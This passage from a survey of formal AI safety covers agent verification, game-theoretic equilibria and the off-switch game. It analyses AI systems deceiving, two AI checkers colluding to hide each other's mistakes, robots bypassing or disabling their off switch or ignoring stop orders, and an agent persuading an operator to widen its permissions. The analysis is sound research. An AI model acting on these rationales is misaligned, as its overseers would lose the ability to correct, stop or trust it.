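A rule about sensitive files also depends on knowing which files are sensitive, and often a system can only estimate this. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) handles this uncertainty by calculating an upper bound on the risk over the agent's whole sequence of actions. If a classifier misses 1% of sensitive files and its errors are independent, an agent that opens 50 sensitive files has a 39% chance of opening at least one that the classifier missed.

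Moon and Varshney deliberately exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method, because judging them requires interpreting what the text means. An agent can therefore send a permitted message to a permitted person even if the message is false. This also limits the containment, because an agent could persuade an operator to add a tool to the approved list. The proof would still hold, but for the longer list.

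### The wider programme of guaranteed safe AI

Moon and Varshney present their work as a step towards what Dalrymple and colleagues call *guaranteed safe AI*, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Moon and Varshney don't place their proof on these scales, so the last column of the table is an estimate.

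| Component | Lowest level | Highest level | The PocketFlow proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Close to 5, but only for rules about actions |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Everything people might want, in all contexts | About 3: limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
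| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check | About 9: a sound proof |

The first and second rows are connected. The PocketFlow proof needs no model of the outside world because its specification doesn't cover the outside world. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, without a world model we can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas we usually care about outcomes. For example, we could verify that an agent calls only approved tools without a world model, but we would need one to verify that nobody loses money because of the agent.

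Narrow specifications can still be valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with systems such as a computer that provably blocks logins without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden sequences would be much easier to write than a definition of harm.

### A correct proof about the wrong world

A proof that relies on a world model can be correct while the system is dangerous, because the model is wrong. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, direct this objection at guaranteed safe AI. They study agents that act rationally on mistaken beliefs. In one of their games, honesty earns 10 points, while deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if the agent gets caught. If the agent expects to get caught with probability p, deception is worth

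100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p

which is more than 10 whenever p is below 0.45. An agent that cannot believe p is above 0.1 values deception at 80 points or more. If the true probability is 0.9, it loses 80 points on average, and no amount of experience corrects it because the truth lies outside the beliefs it can hold.

Xu and colleagues tested language models from six families in this game. Models whose instructions made them overconfident deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. The experiment shows how models act on a false belief imposed by their instructions, but it doesn't measure how often training produces such beliefs. Xu and colleagues argue that a policy like this could pass a verifier and still be catastrophic.

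This example doesn't quite fit guaranteed safe AI, where the world model belongs to the verifier and need not match the agent's beliefs. The verifier checks whether the policy meets a safety specification, not whether it earns the most points, so a specification that forbids deception would reject this policy at any value of p. The example is more relevant if developers train the verifier's world model with machine learning, an option Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, because a learned model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations.

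The objection is stronger when it concerns the verifier's own model. Suppose an AI controls the pressure in a tank, and a proof shows that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar, the tank's limit according to the model. If corrosion has lowered the real limit to 7 bar, the proof is still valid, but the tank can burst.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model should include its own uncertainty. The developer could require safety for any limit between 6 and 10 bar, which would keep the pressure below 6 bar but reduce output. They also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is less convincing, because an AI might plan well using a learned model that no human can read. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour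 may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability. An AI could also cause great harm by correcting its plan as it goes, without predicting everything in advance.

Their best practical answer is to keep checking the assumptions after deployment. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the conditions in the world model still hold. If they don't, the car switches to a backup system with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about its surroundings.

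Xu and colleagues also object that verification applies to a fixed policy, while an agent may go on learning. Developers can verify the policy again after each change, or use a proof like Moon and Varshney's, which covers every policy. Monitoring deals with changes in the surroundings, but only those that its designers thought to measure. A pressure gauge on the corroded tank would show nothing unusual, so the operators would need a sensor that measures the thickness of the wall.

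## Two small games in which near-equilibrium play gives no assurance

Moon and Varshney's proof holds whatever the agent inside the boundary does. Arguments from game theory instead assume that each player does what is best for it. Showing that safe behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, does not establish that well-trained AI systems will behave safely. Learned policies are at best close to an equilibrium, and two small games show how little that can guarantee.

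### One erratic player at the bargaining table

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes n agents bargaining around a table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 each and those who stay get 0.

Everyone staying is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who leaves alone gets 1 instead of 2. A group can't do better by leaving together either, because no outcome gives anyone more than 2. But if one player leaves for no good reason, everyone who stays gets nothing.

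Suppose that each of the other players leaves by mistake with probability p, independently. A player who stays gets 2 only if all n − 1 others stay too, so staying is better than leaving only while

2(1 − p)^(n − 1) > 1

This requires p to be below about 7.4% for 10 players, 0.7% for 100 and 0.07% for 1,000.

Even below the limit, the bargaining can still fail often. With 100 players and p = 0.5%, staying is worth about 1.22 on average and is still the best response, but at least one of the other 99 players leaves in 39% of meetings. Above the limit, a sensible player leaves too. Everyone leaving is also an equilibrium, since a player who stays alone gets 0.

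The limit holds only if the players' mistakes are independent. If the other 99 players are copies of one model that always make the same mistake together, staying is the better choice as long as the probability of that mistake is below 50%. An analyst therefore needs to know how the players' mistakes are related as well as how common they are.

Halpern gives several reasons why a player might behave unexpectedly. Its computer may be faulty, it may misunderstand the game, or it may want something that the payoffs leave out. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, almost 70% of users shared no files, as simple self-interest would predict, but the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of the responses. Their owners may just have enjoyed providing music for everyone else. A learned policy may also behave unexpectedly because its training never covered the situation.

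### Resilience and immunity

Computer scientists have definitions that separate the strength of this equilibrium from its weakness:

- A set of strategies is *k-resilient* if no group of up to k players can gain by changing strategy together.
- It is *t-immune* if, whatever any group of up to t players does, none of the other players ends up worse off.
- It is *(k,t)-robust* if it is both k-resilient and t-immune.

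*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) describes two versions of resilience. The weaker one rules out changes that benefit every member of the group, while the stronger one rules out changes that benefit even one member.

A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust, which means it protects against one greedy player and no erratic ones. Everyone staying at the bargaining table is k-resilient for every k, but it is not even 1-immune. Resilience is enough when the worry is that agents will break the rules for profit, but it doesn't help with an agent that breaks them by accident, because that agent will do so even at a loss.

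Brenguier (2013), in *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games*, makes immunity a matter of degree by allowing the other players to lose up to r. In the bargaining game, if one player leaves, the others can each lose 2, their whole payoff. Brenguier also points out that the strategies that sustain an equilibrium can make a fault worse. Players often deter cheating by threatening to punish it, and if a faulty device triggers the punishment, the punishment can block a network protocol for everyone.

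Every game with finitely many players and strategies has a Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random, but many have no robust equilibrium. *Does Nash Envy Immunity?* (Yu, 2018) proves that even a two-player game can lack one. Yu also cites work by Gradwohl and Reingold on special classes of large games, in which honest players in an equilibrium lose almost nothing as long as the number of faulty players stays below a threshold.

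A trusted mediator can make robust equilibria possible. Halpern's example is a general who must get an order to attack or retreat to a group of soldiers, some of whom may be traitors. All the loyal soldiers must end up doing the same thing, and if the general is loyal, it must be what the general wants. With a mediator this is easy, because the general reports the order to the mediator, who passes it to everyone. Without one, the players can achieve the same result by talking among themselves if

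n > 3k + 3t

where n is the number of players. Protecting against one greedy player and one erratic player takes at least 7 players by this formula, and protecting against one greedy player and 10 erratic ones takes 34.

Designers can also change the game so that players who stay at the table still get 2 as long as no more than five leave. Staying would then be 5-immune. Changing the game this way is probably easier than making 100 players reliable to within 0.7%.

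### The trembling-hand test

In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a test of whether an equilibrium holds up when players make small mistakes. He supposed that every player has a trembling hand, so that each possible action has at least a small probability of happening by accident. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if, for some choice of these probabilities shrinking towards zero, each player's equilibrium strategy remains a best response to the others' error-prone play.

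Everyone staying at the bargaining table passes the test however many players there are, because the test requires only that some error rate be small enough, and this game always has one. With 100 players, we can start at p = 0.5% and shrink it from there. With a million players, we can start at one mistake in 10 million decisions.

The test does reject some equilibria. If leavers got 2 instead of 1, everyone staying would still be an equilibrium, because nobody would gain by leaving. But leaving would be better if the others had any chance of making a mistake. The test therefore shows whether the margin is positive or zero, but not how large it is. A designer would need the 0.7% figure and an estimate of how often the real players make mistakes.

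### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Suppose they play 100 rounds and both know this in advance. In every Nash equilibrium, both players defect in every round. To prove this, suppose an equilibrium included some cooperation, and consider the last round in which either player might cooperate. That player would earn more by defecting in that round, either 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. The player would lose nothing in later rounds, because both players were going to defect in those rounds anyway, and a player who defects always gets at least 1. The player therefore gains by changing strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

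If both players use *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move, they cooperate throughout and earn 300 points each, compared with 100 each in equilibrium. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, when the other player can no longer retaliate. This earns 99 × 3 + 5 = 302 points. A player who also defects earlier earns at most 301.

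A player who uses tit-for-tat gives up at most 2 points over 100 rounds, or 0.02 per round. In an *approximate equilibrium*, no player could gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing strategy alone, so mutual tit-for-tat is one with an epsilon of 0.02 per round. The economist Roy Radner showed in 1980 that long but finite games allow this kind of cooperation.

The two outcomes are less than 1% apart by the measure that defines near-optimal play, but the players' choices differ in every round. Requiring a smaller epsilon doesn't solve the problem, because in a 1,000-round game the same strategies are within 0.002 per round of equilibrium.

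Whether cooperation is harmless depends on what the moves stand for. Suppose a company has two AI systems check each other's work over 100 tasks, with the payoffs above. "Defect" means reporting the other system's mistakes, and "cooperate" means keeping quiet about them. Two systems whose scores are within 1% of the best possible response could keep quiet about every mistake, so the designer can't conclude that they will report each other just because that is the only equilibrium outcome.

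Similar payoffs do not guarantee similar strategies in a one-round game either. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that a small change in the payoffs changes a strategy's exploitability only slightly, but can abruptly change the equilibrium strategy that a standard solver computes. The theorem is about payoffs and solvers, and does not guarantee how a trained model will behave.

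### Changing what counts as an equilibrium

Few people find the prediction of 100 defections convincing. Halpern notes that people in experiments often cooperate throughout, and that it is hard to call them irrational when they do so much better than players who always defect. His explanation is that the best response to tit-for-tat requires keeping track of the round number, which takes memory. If using memory lowers a player's score even slightly, and players value later rewards less than earlier ones, tit-for-tat becomes an exact equilibrium in a long enough game. For example, if each round counts for 5% less than the one before, the extra 2 points in round 100 are worth only about 0.012.

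*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gets a similar result by restricting how players can change their strategies. Each player follows the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever" with the same probability at every point in the game, so a player can't defect in the last round without becoming more likely to defect earlier. For the payoffs above, full cooperation is then an equilibrium whenever the game has at least three rounds.

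Both are reasonable accounts of how players might think. For the company with two AI checkers, they change the prediction from "the systems will always report mistakes" to "the systems may never report them". An argument that relies on one solution concept needs some evidence that the AI systems reason the way that concept assumes.

### Why dominant strategies are sturdier

A *dominant strategy* is best for a player whatever the others do. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant. If the other player cooperates with probability q, defecting earns 1 + 4q on average and cooperating earns 3q, so defecting earns 1 + q more, which is at least 1.

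A player who cooperates with probability c therefore gives up at least c points on average, so a player within 0.02 of the best possible payoff cooperates at most 2% of the time. In this game, unlike the repeated one, near-optimal play must be close to optimal play.

Always defecting is not dominant over 100 rounds. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5 + 99 = 104 points, while the best response earns 302. The best strategy now depends on what the other player will do, so any guarantee again relies on predicting that.

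If a player has a dominant strategy, the designer doesn't need to assume anything about the other players' competence, motives or mistakes. The designer does still have to assume that the payoffs are right, that the list of possible actions is complete and that the player finds the dominant strategy. Proving dominance is often much harder than proving an equilibrium, which is one reason theorists of AI debate, discussed later, work with several solution concepts.

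A dominant strategy also doesn't protect a player from being hurt when the other deviates. In the game Yu uses to show that immune equilibria may not exist, two friends choose between a film and shopping. They get 4 each if both see the film and 0 each if both shop. If they split up, the one at the film gets 1 and the shopper gets 3. Seeing the film is dominant because it gives a player 4 rather than 3 if the other sees it, and 1 rather than 0 if the other shops. But if one friend goes shopping after a quarrel, the other drops from 4 to 1 despite having made the best choice.

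### Language models and the story around a game

Whether any of this applies to language models depends on whether they respond to the payoffs. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark that keeps the choices and payoffs fixed and changes only the story. In their comparison, the players are either chief executives at a business meeting or friends looking for a compromise. The table shows how often three models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant, and in Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is dominant.

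| Model | Dilemma, business | Dilemma, friends | Delight, business | Delight, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% | 19.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 86.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 always defected, the dominant strategy, in the business version of the dilemma and almost never defected in the version with friends. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest that a model might cooperate because it expects the other player to, because it follows a social norm, or because it has learned to associate friendship stories with cooperation. If the model is maximizing only its own points, expecting the other player to cooperate can't justify cooperating, since defecting earns more whatever the other player does. The model may in effect be giving weight to the friend's payoff, in which case it is playing a different game from the one the analyst wrote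 down.

A model can play consistently and still play badly. GPT-3.5 was the most consistent of the three, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that the story makes no difference, but it usually didn't cooperate in Prisoner's Delight even though cooperating was always better for it.

These results are weaker than the name "benchmark" suggests, because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the cooperation rates off charts that Lorè and Heydari published in 2024 and did not run any models themselves. The charts were based on 300 trials for each combination of model, game and story. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also shrank the effects by 30% as a precaution, which affects the 0.97 score but not the table. Averaged over the four games and three models, all of which are now old, the friendship story raised cooperation by 31 percentage points after shrinking, or about 44 before.

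Newer studies still find that presentation matters, though the effects they report are often smaller. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) measured how often 14 models made the equilibrium choice in the prisoner's dilemma and a similar game, Chicken. Adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story raised this rate by 7.7 points. When models saw only the payoffs of 490 prisoner's dilemmas, with no story, the average rate was 91%. In coordination games, shuffling the order of the options lowered models' scores by 10.5 points.

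Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should change nothing, because it is like stating the payoffs in pence instead of pounds. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that this scaling substantially changed how often five commercial models cooperated. Some pairs of models moved in opposite directions, and the effect depended strongly on the language of the prompt.

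Researchers can also misdescribe the game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version, which compared models' play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the prediction that players always defect. The game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts left this out, so the models could not reason backwards from a known last round. They cooperated 89% to 95% of the time throughout, which can be equilibrium behaviour when players don't know when the game will end.

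### A theorem that reasoning agents approach equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, is more optimistic, and argues that reasoning agents will reach near-equilibrium play without special training. In every round, each agent in the theory:

1. updates its beliefs about the other player's strategy, using Bayes' rule and the moves so far;
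2. picks one possible strategy at random, with probabilities given by those beliefs;
3. plays a best response to the strategy it picked.

Kang proves that if such agents play a game forever, their play will almost certainly, from some point on, stay close to that of some approximate equilibrium. The proof assumes that each agent starts with a finite list of strategies its opponent might be using, and that the real one is on the list. The opponent's moves must eventually rule out any strategy on the list that would call for a different response, and the agent must work out the best response correctly and carry it out. The theorem also excludes a class of games that Kang illustrates with rock-paper-scissors.

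Kang defends some of this with research suggesting that language models update their predictions in a roughly Bayesian way. An opponent that learns during the game is not a problem in principle, because its way of learning is a fixed strategy. But that strategy still has to be on the list, and the argument doesn't cover an opponent whose developer replaces the model halfway through the game.

Even if the assumptions hold, the conclusion is weak for safety purposes. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes, and play can be close to different equilibria in different rounds. Infinitely repeated games also have a huge number of equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the players are patient enough, cooperating forever and defecting forever can both be equilibrium outcomes, along with many patterns in between.

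The experiments illustrate this problem. Kang had two copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play five games for at least 200 rounds, and scored their moves in rounds 190 to 200 over 20 runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the broadest score counted both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as successes, so two players tossing coins would have scored 50%. The model scored 100% even when it chose its moves without explicit reasoning.

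A stricter test counted only a particular cooperative pattern, and the prompt encouraged the model to expect its opponent to follow that pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model scored 0% when it chose directly or predicted only the next move, and 99.5% when it used the full three-step method. The full method scored 72.7% when the model had to learn the payoffs from noisy observations. These results show that a model can carry out the method when researchers supply a list of strategies and an opponent that reasons identically, but not that agents from different companies would satisfy the assumptions on their own.

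Kang is interested in equilibrium mainly because it makes markets stable and predictable. The paper cites studies in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. Agents that settled into such pricing could satisfy the theorem while their customers kept paying too much.

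## The shutdown game and a fallible person at the switch

In the *off-switch game*, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the robot and the human want exactly the same thing. Even so, the argument that the robot will let the human switch it off depends on the human making few mistakes.

The game addresses the old worry that a robot could have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to value survival. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working. Their robot pursues the human's preferences but is unsure what they are, so it learns something useful when the human presses the switch.

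### Why an uncertain robot waits

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. If the human allows it, the result is worth U, and if the human presses the switch, it is worth 0.

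If the robot doesn't wait for the human's decision, it can act and earn the average of U, or switch itself off and earn 0. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting earns the average of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as both alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

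Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting earns 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting earns 9 on average, because the human stops the action when it is bad.

The guarantee that the robot will prefer to wait depends on both its uncertainty about U and the human's good judgement. If the robot already knows U, the human's decision adds nothing, and waiting can only tie with the best alternative. If acting earns 7 and the switch is triggered at random, waiting earns 7 times the chance that it isn't triggered, which is never better than acting.

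### What human error does to the incentive

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting earns

9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If a tired operator gets one decision in four wrong, the robot does better by bypassing the switch, which by its own estimate also benefits the operator.

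The limit depends on how likely the robot thinks a bad outcome is. If p is that probability, G the gain from a good action and L the loss from a bad one, waiting is better when

e < pL / (pL + (1 − p)G)

With the same gain of 10 and loss of 20, the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the action is bad | Acting earns | Waiting earns | Highest error rate at which waiting is better |
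|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

A robot that learns from experience will usually move down this table. An operator who errs 5% of the time may be reliable enough for the robot in its first month but not in its twelfth, even though the operator hasn't changed.

Sometimes bypassing the human is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also use a more realistic model of error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The human allows an action with probability

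1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human wrongly stops the +10 action 12% of the time and allows the −20 action 2% of the time, so waiting earns about 7.9 and the robot waits. With β = 10, these rates are 27% and 12%, waiting earns 6.3, and the robot acts.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of waiting is

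σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s is how fast the chance of approval rises with U, averaged over the robot's beliefs. More uncertainty raises the advantage, and a stronger opinion about the action lowers it.

A designer might therefore want to make the robot more doubtful than the evidence justifies, but the extra doubt can reduce what the robot earns. Suppose the human errs 5% of the time and the true chance of a bad outcome is 1%. A robot that believes the chance is 10% waits and earns 9.4, when it could have earned 9.7 by acting. The opposite mistake leads to a larger loss here. If the true chance is 10% and the robot believes it is 1%, it acts and earns 7, when waiting would have earned 8.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss from excessive doubt rises more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose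 from.

They also point out that the switch is the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn about the human's preferences another way, it might disable the switch, learn about them, and then decide for itself.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that a game with an irrational player is not fully game-theoretic. In their version, both players are rational, but chance decides whether the human's goal is U or its exact opposite, −U. They model a human who errs 5% of the time as a rational human with a 5% chance of having the opposite goal. This covers any kind of irrationality, because the human has only two options and every error is a choice of the worse one. It also works for any beliefs the robot has about U.

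The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of these two cases. Separating the human's two error rates matters a great deal. If the human wrongly stops a good action with probability f and misses a bad one with probability m, waiting in the first example earns

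9(1 − f) − 2m

If the operator never stops a good action but misses 90% of the bad ones, the expected payoff from waiting is 7.2, so the robot waits. If the operator catches every bad action but also stops 25% of the good ones, the payoff from waiting is 6.75, so the robot bypasses the switch. A test that checks only whether the robot waits would therefore favour the first operator, who approves almost everything, over the second, who would have prevented every bad outcome.

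The effects can be stranger with more than one robot. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, analysed two robots that could each ask a human for supervision. When the robots were unsure what kind of game they were playing with each other, in some cases one became more inclined to ask as the human became less rational.

### When the robot is wrong about value

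In these analyses human error is a modelled departure, because the robot knows the error rates and allows for them. People want an off switch mainly for departures that nobody modelled, including mistakes in the robot itself. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how one such mistake defeats the guarantee. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows.)

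In Carey's example, the human's preferences are one of two types, with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second, and a safe action is worth 1 to both. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 for the first type and 54 for the second. The faulty robot therefore prefers the risky action whichever type the human is. It treats an order to stop only as information about the human's type, so it takes the risky action even when told to stop.

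The disaster happens in 5% of cases and costs 2.5 on average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses at least 0.6 on average, with or without an off switch. Carey tried several repairs:

- *Hard-coding obedience.* The human orders the safe action, and presses the switch if the robot disobeys. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. It fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the situations in which the switch works.
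- *Rewarding shutdown.* If the reward is large, the working robot shuts itself down too, and the human gets nothing.
- *Compensating the robot.* The robot receives as much for shutting down as it expected to earn by continuing once it could be switched off. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would cost it anything, but not if avoiding it brings a tiny benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

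Carey built this example to fail, so it doesn't show how often real systems would have such errors. It does show that the theorem about waiting requires the robot to have a correct model of what people might value, which is a lot to assume about the system the switch is meant to stop. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty, much like Moon and Varshney's boundary around an agent. Carey also wants the system to have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. Ensuring that the system has these incentives is harder than verifying the module's code.

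### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the perfectly rational human and the shared payoffs, but drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their example, an assistant has code that should delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

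| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is +2, so the pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which earns (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal way to play, so even a faultless human can't count on the assistant waiting.

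Communication can fix this example. If the assistant says which code it has, the human runs only code that matches the computer, and the pair earns 2. In general, if either player can pass on everything it knows, the other can make the decision alone.

Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant may defer less to a better-informed human. In the file example, suppose the human doesn't know the version either. The best the pair can do is then 0.5, which they can achieve if the assistant always waits and the human always approves. Once the human learns the version, optimal play requires the assistant to run legacy code without asking, because the human would now block some legacy code that is worth running.

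Limiting what the assistant knows, or letting it exchange limited information with the human, can also reduce deference. The shared payoff never falls when either player gets more information, so an evaluator who counts how often an assistant defers may disagree with one who measures results. It is also hard for the human to tell whether an assistant acts alone because it knows more or because it has a sign error.

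### Learning preferences from a wrong model of people

A robot that treats human choices as evidence needs a model of how people choose. A common method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes such a model and finds the preferences that make the observed choices most likely. The approval formula with β is a typical model. An observed approval rate q then implies that the action is worth

U = β × ln(q / (1 − q))

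An 88% approval rate with β = 5 implies that U is about 10. If the true β is 5.5, U is about 11, so a 10% error in β leads to a 10% error in the estimate of U.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, find a condition that keeps errors under control more generally. Roughly, raising the value of chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate choose vanilla. Under the formal version of this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most

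(2 / c) × D

where D measures the average difference between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply choices distinguish between different preferences. If D is 0.01 and c is 1, the limit is 0.02. If c is only 0.01, the limit is 2, so a small modelling error can still matter when the choices reveal little.

Hong and colleagues prove that, without the condition, a person's behaviour can be as close as we like to the model in every situation and still lead to an error more than half as large as the largest possible one, measured by squared distance. Their proof covers continuous actions, such as steering angles, and changes the person's behaviour only at the exact angles in the data. The robot sees only these angles, but they are such a tiny part of everything the person might do that overall behaviour barely changes.

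Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. In simple grid worlds and a lunar landing game, with both simulated biases and data from real people, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred preferences. But they measured the error in the inferred preferences, not the harm from acting on them. They acknowledge that some environments greatly amplify small errors in preferences, so they could not give a general limit on the harm.

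Larger modelling errors are a separate problem. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that always assumed the person made noisy but far-sighted choices, as in the formula above. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they can see both will conclude that the distant reward isn't worth much more to them.

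In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) aim to describe exactly which wrong models each standard method can tolerate. The safe environmental envelope addresses the same kind of question about a machine's surroundings. They treat it as well known that the standard models are wrong in most applications, so how much error a method can withstand matters more than whether its model is correct.

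### Ranking obedience above the task

Since people are hard to model, some researchers have tried to make AI systems *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown, without relying on what the system believes about the human. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. waiting for the human;
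2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that a lower priority can't outweigh a higher one. For example, let the weights be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and let the task score lie between −1 and 1. On the highest priority, waiting scores +1 and acting alone scores −1, so acting alone loses 20 points. It could gain at most 12 points from truthfulness, 5 from avoiding irreversible effects and 2 from the task, or 19 in total. It can't gain any from keeping the switch usable, because waiting already gets the full score for that. The agent therefore waits, by a margin of at least 1 point.

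This holds however often the human errs and whatever each side knows. The operator who stopped 25% of the good actions would keep control but lose 0.25 per action compared with letting the robot act. Keeping control does not ensure that the human benefits, since Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and harmful, or beneficial and not corrigible. To show that this design does no harm on average, Nayebi assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever the evidence makes the action look worse than shutdown. The no-harm result therefore still depends on the human's judgment, unlike the obedience result.

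The scores themselves also have to be right. If training produces a slightly wrong version of the weighted sum, the theorem limits the probability of failure to

C × (planning error + 4 × error in the sum)

where C adds up 1 divided by each of three margins. In the example, C is at least 1 because one margin is 1 point. An error of 0.01 points thus gives a limit of at least 4%, and an error of 0.25 points rules out nothing, on a scale where acting alone costs 20 points. Raising the weights widens the margins but multiplies any errors in the corresponding scores. Although Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, the theorem uses the largest error in any possible situation, and tests on a sample of situations can't establish that.

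The version for agents that take many steps is weaker still. It requires every margin to exceed

2Sγ / (1 − γ)

where S is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible score, and γ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, while S is more than four times that weight. A little algebra shows that γ must then be below 1/9, so the theorem covers only agents that barely look ahead. A patient agent might disobey once to avoid shutdown, because it would then have many more steps in which to collect points for waiting. Even with γ = 0.1, the limit on the failure probability is multiplied by 11 for two steps and by 11,111 for five.

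Nayebi also considers attackers who rewrite an agent's values. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave. If one existed, we could use it to determine whether any computer program ever finishes, by building an agent that misbehaves only when that program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi suggests that this is enough for tests of the length now in use. Nayebi acknowledges that the signals for truthfulness and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours.

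### Rewarding the agent as if it could refuse

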